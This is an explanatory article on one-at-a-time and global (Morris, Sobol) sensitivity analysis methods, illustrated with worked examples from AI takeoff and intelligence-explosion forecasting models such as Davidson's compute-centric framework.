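# One-at-a-time and global sensitivity analysis of AI takeoff models

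## What AI takeoff models calculate and why their inputs matter

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that do a modest share of human intellectual work to AI systems that do nearly all of it. A takeoff model estimates how long this transition would take by calculating how fast AI progress or economic growth accelerates as AI automates research and other work. The calculation depends on poorly known quantities, such as the computing power required to train a system that can do most jobs, or the rate at which research gets harder.

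Sensitivity analysis examines which uncertain inputs most affect a model's result. In a one-at-a-time sweep, the analyst changes one input and keeps the others at a baseline of best-guess values. In a global sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges and attributes the change in the output to them. The two approaches can disagree when there are interactions, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Takeoff models have many interactions.

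Some organisations already plan around such models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks. One of its background assumptions, for which it cites research on economic growth models, is that automated research could set off runaway acceleration. Because this would leave people very little calendar time to react, the approach allows for AI systems taking over part of the safety work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, calls for influential takeoff models to receive scrutiny on the same scale as climate models, including transparent sensitivity analyses.

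### Dates and durations

A takeoff model can estimate the date of a milestone or the time between two milestones. Readers often confuse the two. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) focuses on a duration, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the forecast as about three years, which could apply to a takeoff that begins next year or in 2060.

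Davidson also separates capability takeoff from impact takeoff. He measures impact takeoff by how long annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He also discusses a test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment can hold impact back for decades after the capabilities exist. Davidson trusts his capability forecasts more because every impact forecast requires additional assumptions.

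Dates and durations can even move in opposite directions. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. He points out that if the computing power needed to train AGI stays the same, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

### Compute-centric models

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) describes a model in which AI capabilities rise continuously with the computation used in training. The modeller sets a training requirement for AGI and a lower one for some weaker system, both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. To account for better algorithms, Davidson measures training in "effective compute", the FLOP that 2020 algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Effective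 compute rises with spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and software efficiency.

His worked example puts the weaker system at 10^30 FLOP and AGI at 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%, which together make 110%. The passage then takes

ln(10^6) / 1.10 = 13.8 / 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years.

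The following calculations use these figures but are not in Davidson's report. In this simplified model, multiplying both training requirements by ten delays each milestone by 2.1 years, but the passage between them still takes 12.6 years. The level of the requirements therefore affects the dates but not the duration, so a finding about one output does not carry over to the other. Halving the gap to three orders of magnitude shortens the passage to 6.3 years, and so does doubling the growth rate with the original gap. Adding these two savings of 6.3 years would predict an instantaneous takeoff, but making both changes together gives 3.1 years. The inputs therefore interact, even in a model with only two inputs and one division.

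The full compute-centric models add feedback. AI that can do some tasks also does some of the research on software and chips, and its rising value attracts investment, so growth rates rise during takeoff instead of staying constant. The inputs also constrain one another. The gap cannot exceed the distance from the largest existing training run, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when Davidson wrote, to the AGI requirement. With his median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be at most about 12 orders of magnitude. With a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, the limit is 5.5 (again calculated from his figures), so lowering the requirement that far while keeping a six-order gap gives the model an impossible combination of inputs.

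### Growth-based models and the condition r > 1

Growth-based models start from an equation for the production of ideas, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review its later use for computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

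dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

- A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is its rate of change over time.
- R is research output, the effective amount of research going on at that moment.
- δ (delta) is a positive constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling R doubles the rate of progress; below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
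- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more each advance slows the next.

In the simplest case AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and A measures how efficiently software uses those chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R = kA for some constant k. Substitute this into the equation and divide by A, and the growth rate of the technology is

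(dA/dt)/A = δ k^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Economists write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research, or roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, from better software on fixed hardware.

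*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values in the formula, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months.

The result is sensitive to the second digit of those inputs. If λ is 14% lower, at about 1.2, the same formula gives 32 months, and at 1.01 the acceleration disappears. (Both figures are calculations from the published values, not results from Chan and colleagues.) The value of λ is also unsettled. Tadepalli restricts it to at most 1, which rules out 1.40, although r can still exceed 1 if β is small enough.

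### Elasticity of substitution

The derivation above assumed that more automated researchers always mean proportionally more research. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the amount available may be fixed. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute K and cognitive labour L. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A σ of exactly 1 is the intermediate case, called Cobb-Douglas.

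For an illustration with invented numbers, give both inputs equal weight:

R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(K × L). With one unit each of compute and labour, R = 1, and multiplying labour by 100 with compute fixed raises R to 10. The last column of the table repeats the previous section's derivation with L = kA in place of R = kA.

| σ | Research output R after labour grows 100-fold | Ceiling on R with unlimited labour | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
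|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | fails for every r |
| 1 | 10 | none | r > 2 |
| 2 | 30.25 | none | r > 1 |

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the research workforce almost doubles research output, and adding more researchers can never raise it beyond double. Similarly, in the growth model in Davidson's report, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology are fixed.

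The last column matters most for sensitivity analysis. With a baseline of σ = 0.5, sweeping r from 0.5 to 3 never produces self-sustaining acceleration, so r looks irrelevant. If the baseline is σ = 2, the same sweep crosses the threshold and r looks decisive. Both sweeps are correct, but each shows the effect of r only around its own baseline.

### How wide is the output, and which inputs make it wide?

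An uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's output spreads, given what is unknown about the inputs. A sensitivity analysis attributes that spread to particular inputs. Takeoff modelers often use Monte Carlo simulation for the uncertainty analysis. They run the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from probability distributions, and report the distribution of results.

That distribution alone does not show which inputs make it wide. Suppose two analysts both use Davidson's division of a gap by a growth rate. One fixes growth at 110% and draws the gap from between 3 and 12 orders of magnitude, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The other fixes the gap at 6 orders of magnitude and draws the growth rate from between 55% and 220% in the same way. Both get durations from 6.3 to 25.1 years, and their histograms are identical, yet the first analyst should study the gap and the second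 should study growth. When both inputs vary at once, as in any real simulation, the histogram still does not show how much each contributes. The record of which inputs produced which outputs does contain useful information, but extracting it requires a separate analysis.

Tadepalli analyzes both uncertainty and sensitivity. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the random draws, but that figure doesn't show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. A separate analysis of the variance finds that learning one input, the rate of efficiency progress, would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether the explosion occurs.

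Both kinds of analysis depend on the input ranges that the author chose. Widening the distribution of one input will usually increase its share of the spread in the output, even if the model stays the same.

### Four claims an author may want to support

Authors use sensitivity results to support quite different statements, and the evidence that suffices for one may be useless for another.

The most common claim about sensitivity is a ranking of inputs. Davidson, for example, ranks the FLOP gap second only to the AGI training requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. A ranking holds for only one output and one set of input ranges. If it comes from varying one input at a time, it also holds for only one baseline. The choice of baseline matters little when interactions between inputs are weak, but varying one input at a time cannot show whether they are.

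Claiming that an input can be ignored requires stronger evidence than ranking it last. The author needs to show that the input has little effect anywhere in the plausible range, including when the other inputs also vary. The sweep of r at σ = 0.5 would have led an author to drop r, even though it decides the outcome at σ = 2.

The conclusion that acceleration occurs, for example, is robust only if it holds for every plausible combination of inputs. One plausible combination that reverses the conclusion is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so an author making that claim has to search for one, usually by moving several inputs in the unfavourable direction together. Shares of variance help little with this search, because an input with a small share can still reverse the conclusion for some combinations of values. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, all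 above the threshold, but for two of the three subfields the 90% interval reaches well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. These estimates support their conclusion that an explosion is possible, but not a claim that it follows under any reasonable value of r.

Finally, an author may recommend what to measure next. The best candidates are inputs whose exact values, if known, would most reduce uncertainty about the output, so an influential input whose value is already well known is a poor candidate. Tadepalli recommends better data on efficiency progress for this reason. The recommendation also depends on whether anyone can measure the input, which the model cannot determine. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, since outsiders cannot estimate r properly without this information.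 Erdil and colleagues are more pessimistic about the historical record, because it is often unclear which researchers to count as the input to a given line of progress. In many of the cases they have in mind, no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

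## How one-at-a-time sweeps, Morris screening and Sobol indices work

Sweeps, Morris screening and Sobol indices all treat a model as a function that turns k inputs into one output, y = f(x₁, …, x_k). In each method, the analyst chooses an output, gives each input a range or a probability distribution, and runs the model at selected combinations of input values. The methods differ in how the analyst selects the combinations and summarises the results.

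An invented model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

y = (r − 1) · a.

Here r is the returns to software research, uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and a is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, uniform between 0 and 1. A positive y means AI progress accelerates, and a negative y means it slows down. The formula keeps the threshold at r = 1 from the growth-based models and leaves out nearly everything else. Stronger feedback raises y when r is above 1 and lowers it when r is below 1. All results for this model below are illustrative calculations.

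### One-at-a-time sweeps

For each input i, the analyst records how much the output changes when that input alone moves from the baseline x⁰ to another value x_i′:

Δ_i = f(x₁⁰, …, x_i′, …, x_k⁰) − f(x₁⁰, …, x_k⁰).

A one-at-a-time sweep changes one of a model's k inputs, then returns it to its baseline before changing the next. Trying one alternative value per input takes k + 1 runs, including the baseline run. Trying a low and a high value for each takes 2k + 1 runs, and authors often show the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with the most influential input at the top.

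In the example, the midpoints r = 1 and a = 0.5 make a natural baseline, where y = 0. Moving r to 0.5 or 1.5 gives y = −0.25 or y = 0.25. Moving a to 0 or 1 leaves y at 0, because r − 1 is zero at the baseline. The tornado plot therefore has a bar only for r, and an analyst might well drop a from the model.

That would be a mistake, because the same sweep of a moves y from 0 to 0.5 if the baseline is r = 1.5, and from 0 to −0.5 if it is r = 0.5. The sweep from the midpoint also understates how much y can vary. It gives values only between −0.25 and 0.25, but y reaches ±0.5 when a = 1 and r is at either end of its range.

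An analyst who doesn't know whether r exceeds the threshold could easily choose r = 1 as a best guess. Moving the baseline a little only partly helps. At r = 1.2, sweeping a raises y from 0 to 0.2, so the analyst would see that a matters but might also conclude that more feedback always increases acceleration, when it reduces acceleration for half of the range of r.

### How much of the input space a sweep reaches

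One-at-a-time sweeps miss more combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument for this. If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input, and the baseline can be placed at the centre. A sweep moves along one axis at a time and can go at most ½ from the centre, so every point in it lies inside or on a ball of radius ½ that touches the faces of the cube.

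In three dimensions the ball fills 52% of the cube. In ten dimensions its share is

π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.0025,

or 0.25%. The same formula for a model with 30 inputs gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even these figures flatter the sweep, which visits only a few points on the axes and none of the rest of the ball.

Moderate changes to several inputs can produce a combination outside the ball. If ten inputs each move halfway from the baseline to the edge of their range, a distance of 0.25, the resulting point is 0.25 × √10 ≈ 0.79 from the centre, well outside the ball. One-at-a-time sweeps from the centre do not include a takeoff scenario like this, in which ten inputs are all moderately unfavourable.

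Saltelli and Annoni present the argument as possibly definitive. It establishes that a sweep neglects nearly all combinations of inputs, but not how the model behaves at those combinations. If each input has the same effect everywhere, the sweep is still accurate. A Monte Carlo simulation also covers a ten-dimensional cube thinly, but its points fall where most of the volume is, typically about 0.9 from the centre.

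### Morris screening

*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) kept the one-input step but took it from many starting points. The aim was to sort inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with linear, additive effects, and those with nonlinear effects or interactions. The textbook *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) gives the procedure as follows.

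1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1 and restrict it to p evenly spaced levels. With p = 4 the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Choose a step size Δ, usually p / [2(p − 1)], which is 2/3 for four levels.
2. Choose a random starting point. Move one input up or down by Δ, leave it at its new value, move another input, and continue in random order until every input has moved once. The k + 1 points visited form a trajectory.
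3. For each step, calculate the elementary effect of the input that moved:

   EE_i = [f(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_i, …, x_k)] / Δ.

4. Repeat from new random starting points, typically for 10 to 20 trajectories.

Each input then has one elementary effect per trajectory. The mean of these effects is μ, the mean of their absolute values is μ*, and their standard deviation is σ. (Economists also use σ for the elasticity of substitution, which is unrelated.) Morris used μ and σ, and Campolongo and colleagues added μ* in 2007 because positive and negative effects can cancel in μ.

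Two trajectories through the example show the cancellation. The first starts at r = 0.83 and a = 1, where y = −0.17. Raising r by 0.67 takes y to 0.5, and then lowering a by 0.67 takes it to 0.17. Since y is 0.33 higher at the higher value of a, the elementary effect of a is 0.33 / 0.67 = 0.5. The second trajectory starts at r = 0.5 and a = 0. Raising a by 0.67 takes y from 0 to −0.33, so the elementary effect of a is −0.5. The two effects average to zero even though changing a changed y in both trajectories.

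The elementary effect of a equals r − 1 wherever the step starts. If r can take any value in its range, averaging over that range gives, for a,

μ = 0, μ* = 0.25, σ = 0.29.

For a, μ is zero because the increases and decreases in y balance. The μ* of 0.25 means that moving a across its whole range changes y by 0.25 on average, up or down, so the analyst should not drop a. The σ of 0.29 is larger than μ*, so the effect of a varies greatly from one starting point to another. For r, the elementary effect equals a, which gives μ = μ* = 0.5 and σ = 0.29. Here μ equals μ* because raising r never lowers y.

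σ can be high because an input's effect depends on other inputs or because it depends on the input's own value, as in y = x². In the example, σ comes entirely from the interaction, since a enters the formula linearly, but an analyst could not tell this from the three statistics alone.

μ* and σ also depend on the design. On a four-level grid, half the values of r lie at the ends of its range, so a gets a μ* of 0.33 and a σ of 0.37 instead of 0.25 and 0.29. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues warn that analysts generally overlook how profoundly the step size can affect the results. Random trajectories may also bunch together. One remedy, also from Campolongo and colleagues, is to generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and run the model only on the 10 or 20 that lie farthest apart, which improves coverage without adding model runs.

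### Sobol indices

Morris's statistics can rank inputs, but they do not divide the uncertainty in the output into shares. The mathematician Ilya Sobol′ published a method for doing this in 1990, in Russian, and an English version appeared in 1993. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol′, 1990) contains a theorem for splitting a function into parts and a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating how much each part matters. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives a fuller account.

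The theorem writes the output as a constant, plus a function of each input alone, plus a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the inputs together:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(x₁, …, x_k).

Every part except the constant must average to zero over each of its own inputs. This makes the split unique, and if the inputs are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the output. In the example, f₀ = 0 and the other parts are:

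| Part | Formula | Variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| r alone | (r − 1) / 2 | 1/48 | 0.75 |
| a alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r and a together | (r − 1)(a − ½) | 1/144 | 0.25 |
| Total | (r − 1) · a | 1/36 | 1 |

The number of parts soon gets out of hand. A model with k inputs has 2^k − 1 of them besides the constant, which is 1,023 for ten inputs and more than a billion for 30. Analysts therefore usually report only two numbers per input. The first-order index is

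S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] / V(y),

where V is the variance and E(y | x_i) is the average output when x_i has a given value and all other inputs vary. It equals the expected share of output variance that learning x_i exactly would remove. The total-order index, which Homma and Saltelli proposed in 1996, is

T_i = E[V(y | all inputs except x_i)] / V(y).

The total-order index T_i is the expected share of output variance that would remain if every input except x_i were known. It includes the effect of x_i alone and all interactions involving x_i, so it is never smaller than the first-order index S_i.

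The first-order index of r is 0.75, so learning r would remove three quarters of the variance on average. Its total-order index is 1, so learning a but not r would, on average, remove none of the variance.

The first-order index of a is 0, even though learning a can change the uncertainty in y. If a = 0, y must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If a = 1, the variance of y triples from 1/36 to 1/12. Averaged over all possible values of a, the decreases and increases in variance cancel exactly. The total-order index of a is 0.25 because, once r is known, a accounts for all the remaining uncertainty, which is on average a quarter of the original variance.

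The first-order indices add up to 0.75. They add up to 1 only when the output is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of the individual inputs, so the remaining 0.25 comes from the interaction between the two inputs. The total-order indices add up to 1.25 because they count that 0.25 twice, once for each input.

Interactions can account for far more of the variance than this. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues analyse a sum of four products, each a weight multiplied by a variable that averages zero. All four weights have a first-order index of zero, for the same reason as a. First-order effects together account for only 20% of the variance, while the interaction between one weight and its variable accounts for 58%. Ranking the inputs by first-order index would put all the weights last.

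An analyst should use the highest first-order index to choose which single input to measure, and total-order indices near zero to choose which inputs to fix at a constant. Sobol′ proves a bound on the error from fixing an input. The mean squared error, as a share of output variance, is at least the input's total-order index, T_i. If the fixed value is drawn at random, the error is below 3T_i with probability greater than one half.

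With T_a = 0.25, fixing a at any constant gives an error of at least 25%. Fixing it at 0.5 gives exactly 25%. Fixing it at 0 gives 100%, because the simplified model then returns zero for every r.

### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

Analysts can rarely compute exact integrals for a takeoff model with dozens of inputs, so they estimate the indices from model runs. They use a method called pick-freeze, picking new random values for some inputs and freezing the others. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022) describes the design behind the software package of the same name.

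The analyst draws two independent tables of input values, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input i, the analyst then builds a further table AB(i), which copies A except that column i comes from B. The model runs once for every row of every table, or N(k + 2) times in total. The package's default formulas are

S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B) · [f(AB(i)) − f(A)] / V(y)

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(AB(i))]² / V(y),

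where each sum runs over the N rows.

The formula for T_i compares each row of A with the matching row of AB(i). The two rows differ only in input i, so any difference between their outputs comes from that input. The formula averages the squares of these differences over random settings of all the other inputs. The formula for S_i compares matching rows of B and AB(i), which have only input i in common. If their outputs tend to be high or low together, input i must be responsible.

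One row of the example, with invented draws, goes like this:

| Table | r | a | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| AB(r) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| AB(a) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The total-order term in this row is (0.16 + 0.08)² / 2 = 0.0288 for r and (0.16 − 0.08)² / 2 = 0.0032 for a. Over many rows, these terms average 1/36 and 1/144. Dividing them by the output variance of 1/36 gives total-order indices of 1 for r and 0.25 for a.

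The first-order term for a in this row is −0.04 × (0.08 − 0.16) = 0.0032. Other rows give negative terms, and the long-run average is zero. With N = 1,000, the estimate of S_a has a standard error of about 0.02, so it could easily come out as −0.02, although a share of variance cannot be negative. Readers can't tell a small effect from noise unless the sampling error is reported with the indices.

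Pick-freeze resembles Morris screening because both change one input at a time from many starting points. The total-order index averages the squares of the resulting changes in output, while μ* averages their absolute size per unit of step. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* builds on this similarity by testing one sampling design for both methods. Campolongo and colleagues found that μ* is a good proxy for the total-order index, so Morris screening can replace pick-freeze when calculating the index would take too long.

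Modelers can often estimate first-order indices from an existing Monte Carlo simulation without running the model again. They group the runs into narrow ranges of one input and average the output within each group. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, approximates S_i. Total-order indices are harder to estimate from an ordinary simulation because its runs do not come in pairs that differ in a single input.

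### The number of runs

The table below shows how many runs each method needs for a model with 30 inputs. Its last column shows the result for *a* in the two-input example.

| Method | Runs for k inputs | Runs for 30 inputs | Time at one minute per run | Result for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, one alternative value per input | k + 1 | 31 | 31 minutes | no effect |
| Sweep, low and high values | 2k + 1 | 61 | 1 hour | no effect |
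| Morris, 20 trajectories | 20(k + 1) | 620 | 10 hours | μ = 0, μ* = 0.25, σ = 0.29 |
| Sobol, base sample N = 1,000 | 1,000(k + 2) | 32,000 | 22 days | S = 0, T = 0.25 |

The difference matters more for slower models. If one run takes a hundredth of a second, the Sobol analysis finishes in under six minutes, so computing time is no reason to prefer a sweep. If runs take longer, analysts can use Morris screening to find the inputs that matter, fix the rest, and calculate Sobol indices only for those that matter. Cutting 30 inputs to eight would reduce the Sobol analysis from 32,000 runs to 10,000, and the screening would add 620.

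### How common sweeps are in published modelling

In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in their title, abstract or keywords. They took the twenty most-cited articles in each of 19 subject areas, then removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, which left 280.

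Their summary table classifies 42% of the sensitivity analyses as one-at-a-time and 58% as global. The text also counts papers with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis, and gives shares of 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global and 25% unclear or absent. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 20% in business and management.

*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article by Andrea Saltelli for a general audience in UABDivulga, puts the share of analyses that did not vary all inputs together much higher, at about 96% for 2014. The figure comes from a keyword search by Ferretti, Saltelli and Tarantola, who counted a paper as global only if it mentioned a known global technique. The later review explains that this overstates the problem, because the search missed papers that used simple global methods without naming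 them, and its total included papers that did no sensitivity analysis in the strict sense. The review's sample of 280 papers is more reliable, but it probably makes modelling in general look better than it is, because the reviewers chose highly cited papers as likely examples of good practice.

The word "false" in the review's title is too strong for some of these papers. The reviewers judged 61% of the models clearly nonlinear and 7% clearly linear, and concluded that most models need global methods. But a nonlinear model can still be additive, and a sweep with enough values per input describes an additive model correctly. The review does not report how many models had strong interactions, so readers can't tell from it how many published rankings were wrong.

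In medicine, and in economics and finance, the reviewers often found papers that used a Monte Carlo simulation to measure uncertainty and a one-at-a-time sweep to measure sensitivity. The simulation's histogram and the sweep's tornado plot describe different sets of model runs. In the two-input example, the simulation produces outputs from −0.5 to 0.5 with a variance of 1/36. Varying r alone, with a at its baseline of 0.5, produces outputs from −0.25 to 0.25 with a variance of 1/48. A reader who used the tornado plot to explain the histogram would attribute all of the variance to r, although a quarter of it depends on a.

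Modellers have several reasons for staying with one-at-a-time sweeps. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues mention training that emphasises derivatives, confidence in the baseline, and the greater risk that a model will crash when many inputs change at once. They see the crashes as an advantage, since a global analysis almost always exposes errors in the code. A less defensible reason is that varying all the inputs together can make the range of outputs too wide to support any definite conclusion. Puy and colleagues add that some modellers lack the skills or computing resources for global methods, or do not know that they exist.

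### When a sweep is enough

A sweep takes few model runs and shows whether raising an input speeds takeoff up or slows it down. Since only one input moves, only that input can have caused the change. Running the model at, say, twenty values of one input can also show where the output levels off or crosses a threshold, which neither μ* nor a Sobol index shows. Sweeps are useful for checking code as well, because a modeller usually knows in advance which way the output should move.

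One-at-a-time sweeps are also sufficient when the output is additive, meaning that changing an input from one value to another has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The effect of changing several inputs is then the sum of their separate effects. An additive output can be nonlinear, as in y = x₁² + x₂². But the sweep must include enough values of each input. Testing x₁ only at −1 and 1, for example, would hide its effect because both values give the same output.

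Some outputs become additive after taking logarithms. For Davidson's division of a gap by a growth rate, the result is

ln(duration) = ln(gap) − ln(growth rate).

A sweep of this model therefore predicts joint changes correctly, as long as the author reports percentages and multiplies them instead of adding up years saved. No similar fix works for y = (r − 1) · a. The effect of a changes direction at r = 1, and any transformation that preserves the order of the outputs also preserves that reversal.

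An author can check for interactions with one extra run that changes the inputs together. In the example, starting from r = 1 and a = 0.5, the sweep shows that raising r to 1.5 adds 0.25 to y and raising a to 1 adds nothing. If the effects were additive, making both changes would give y = 0.25. It actually gives 0.5, which proves that the model is not additive in this region. A result of 0.25 would have been weaker evidence of additivity, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

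A second sweep shows which inputs interact. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) starts this sweep with all inputs at their new values and moves each one back in turn. In the example, y starts at 0.5. Returning r to 1 lowers it by 0.5, and returning a to 0.5 lowers it by 0.25. These drops are each input's total contribution to the change in y, including interactions. Subtracting the effects from the original sweep, 0.25 for r and 0 for a, leaves an interaction of 0.25 for each. Together, the two sweeps reveal the effect of a that the first one missed, and they take 2(k + 1) runs. For a model with 30 inputs, that is 62 runs, one more than a sweep that tests a low and a high value of each input.

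The paper applies the method to a model of a coolant accident at a nuclear reactor. Interactions dominated the response, and including them substantially changed the ranking of inputs. The method still compares only two points, so interactions may cancel and go unnoticed when raising an input can push the output both up and down, as raising a does here. It is best for disproving additivity. Claiming that interactions are negligible across the whole range requires many starting points, which means using Morris screening or Sobol indices.

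### What Sobol indices leave out

Variance is never negative, so Sobol indices do not show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. The models y = (1 − r) · a and y = (r − 1) · a have the same indices, although higher returns (r) slow progress in the first and speed it up in the second. A scatterplot can show the direction, as can Morris's μ where it is clearly positive or negative, or a few sweeps from different baselines.

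The dependence on input ranges can be strong enough to change the ranking. Suppose new evidence rules out every r below 1, so that r is uniform between 1 and 1.5 while a and the formula stay the same. The indices become:

| Range of r | S for r | S for a | T for r | T for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The input that seemed not worth measuring on its own now ties for first place. Two authors who use the same takeoff model but disagree about r could therefore publish contradictory rankings without either making an error. When the distributions come from an author's judgement, the obvious check is to recalculate the indices with other plausible distributions.

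The usual interpretation of Sobol indices assumes that the inputs are independent and that the output has a finite variance that describes its spread well. Puy and colleagues caution that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Sobol indices can still be computed for a yes-or-no output, since it has a variance.

Finally, the indices do not test whether the model's equations are right. They divide up the variance in the model's output, and as Puy and colleagues stress, this uncertainty belongs to the model and not to the thing it represents. If a takeoff model omits the fact that scarce computing power limits research, the indices will not show the omission. If the model includes the elasticity of substitution but the modeler fixes it at one value, it accounts for none of the variance, even if another value would greatly change the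 result.

A sensitivity analysis can address part of this problem by varying the model's structure, which Razavi and colleagues count among the possible inputs. An author could add a switch that selects an equation with or without a compute bottleneck, assign a probability to each setting, and calculate an index for the switch as for any other input. A high index would show that the choice of equation matters to the result, but deciding which equation is correct would still require evidence from outside the model.

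## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: a parameter sweep beside a Monte Carlo simulation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents the results of the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He ranked the model's inputs with a one-at-a-time sweep and estimated the spread of its forecasts with a Monte Carlo simulation. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues often found this pairing in medicine and economics. The two methods use different sets of runs, so the ranking and the spread need separate assessments.

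### From training runs to automated research

The model's main output is the length of takeoff, which Davidson measures as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could do so within a year. The world must also have enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the tasks.

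A run works like this:

1. The modeller chooses the effective compute needed to train AGI. Davidson's median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. It comes from *Bio Anchors*, an earlier forecasting report that compares AI training with the computation in brains and in evolution.
2. The modeller chooses the effective-compute gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. The best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP. This one input also sets the requirements for all other shares of tasks. The distance from about 1% to 20% is always half the gap, so the 1% mark lies near 10^30.
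3. At each time step, the program multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The product is the effective compute of that run, and it determines which tasks AI can do.
4. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value. Labour in software research then grows at 25% a year, up from about 20%, and labour and capital in hardware research at 17%, up from about 4%. The largest training run also takes a quickly rising share of the world's computing power, until the share reaches a cap.
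5. Research improves software and chips. At first, doubling cumulative research spending gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar.
6. AI takes over its share of the tasks in research and in the wider economy. Research speeds up, GDP grows, and spending on training grows with it, so the next training run is larger.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, software efficiency and FLOP per dollar each follow the idea-production equation of the growth-based models. Hardware research also needs physical capital. The returns to research fall steadily towards zero as each technology approaches its physical limit. Suppose chips are six orders of magnitude from their limit and a doubling of research now doubles FLOP per dollar twice. After three orders of magnitude of improvement, a doubling of research would double FLOP per dollar only once.

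The strength of the feedback depends on how well automated tasks can make up for the ones people still do. In a simplified version without physical capital, automating a share x of tasks raises output by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x),

because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the factor rises to

[1 / (1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ).

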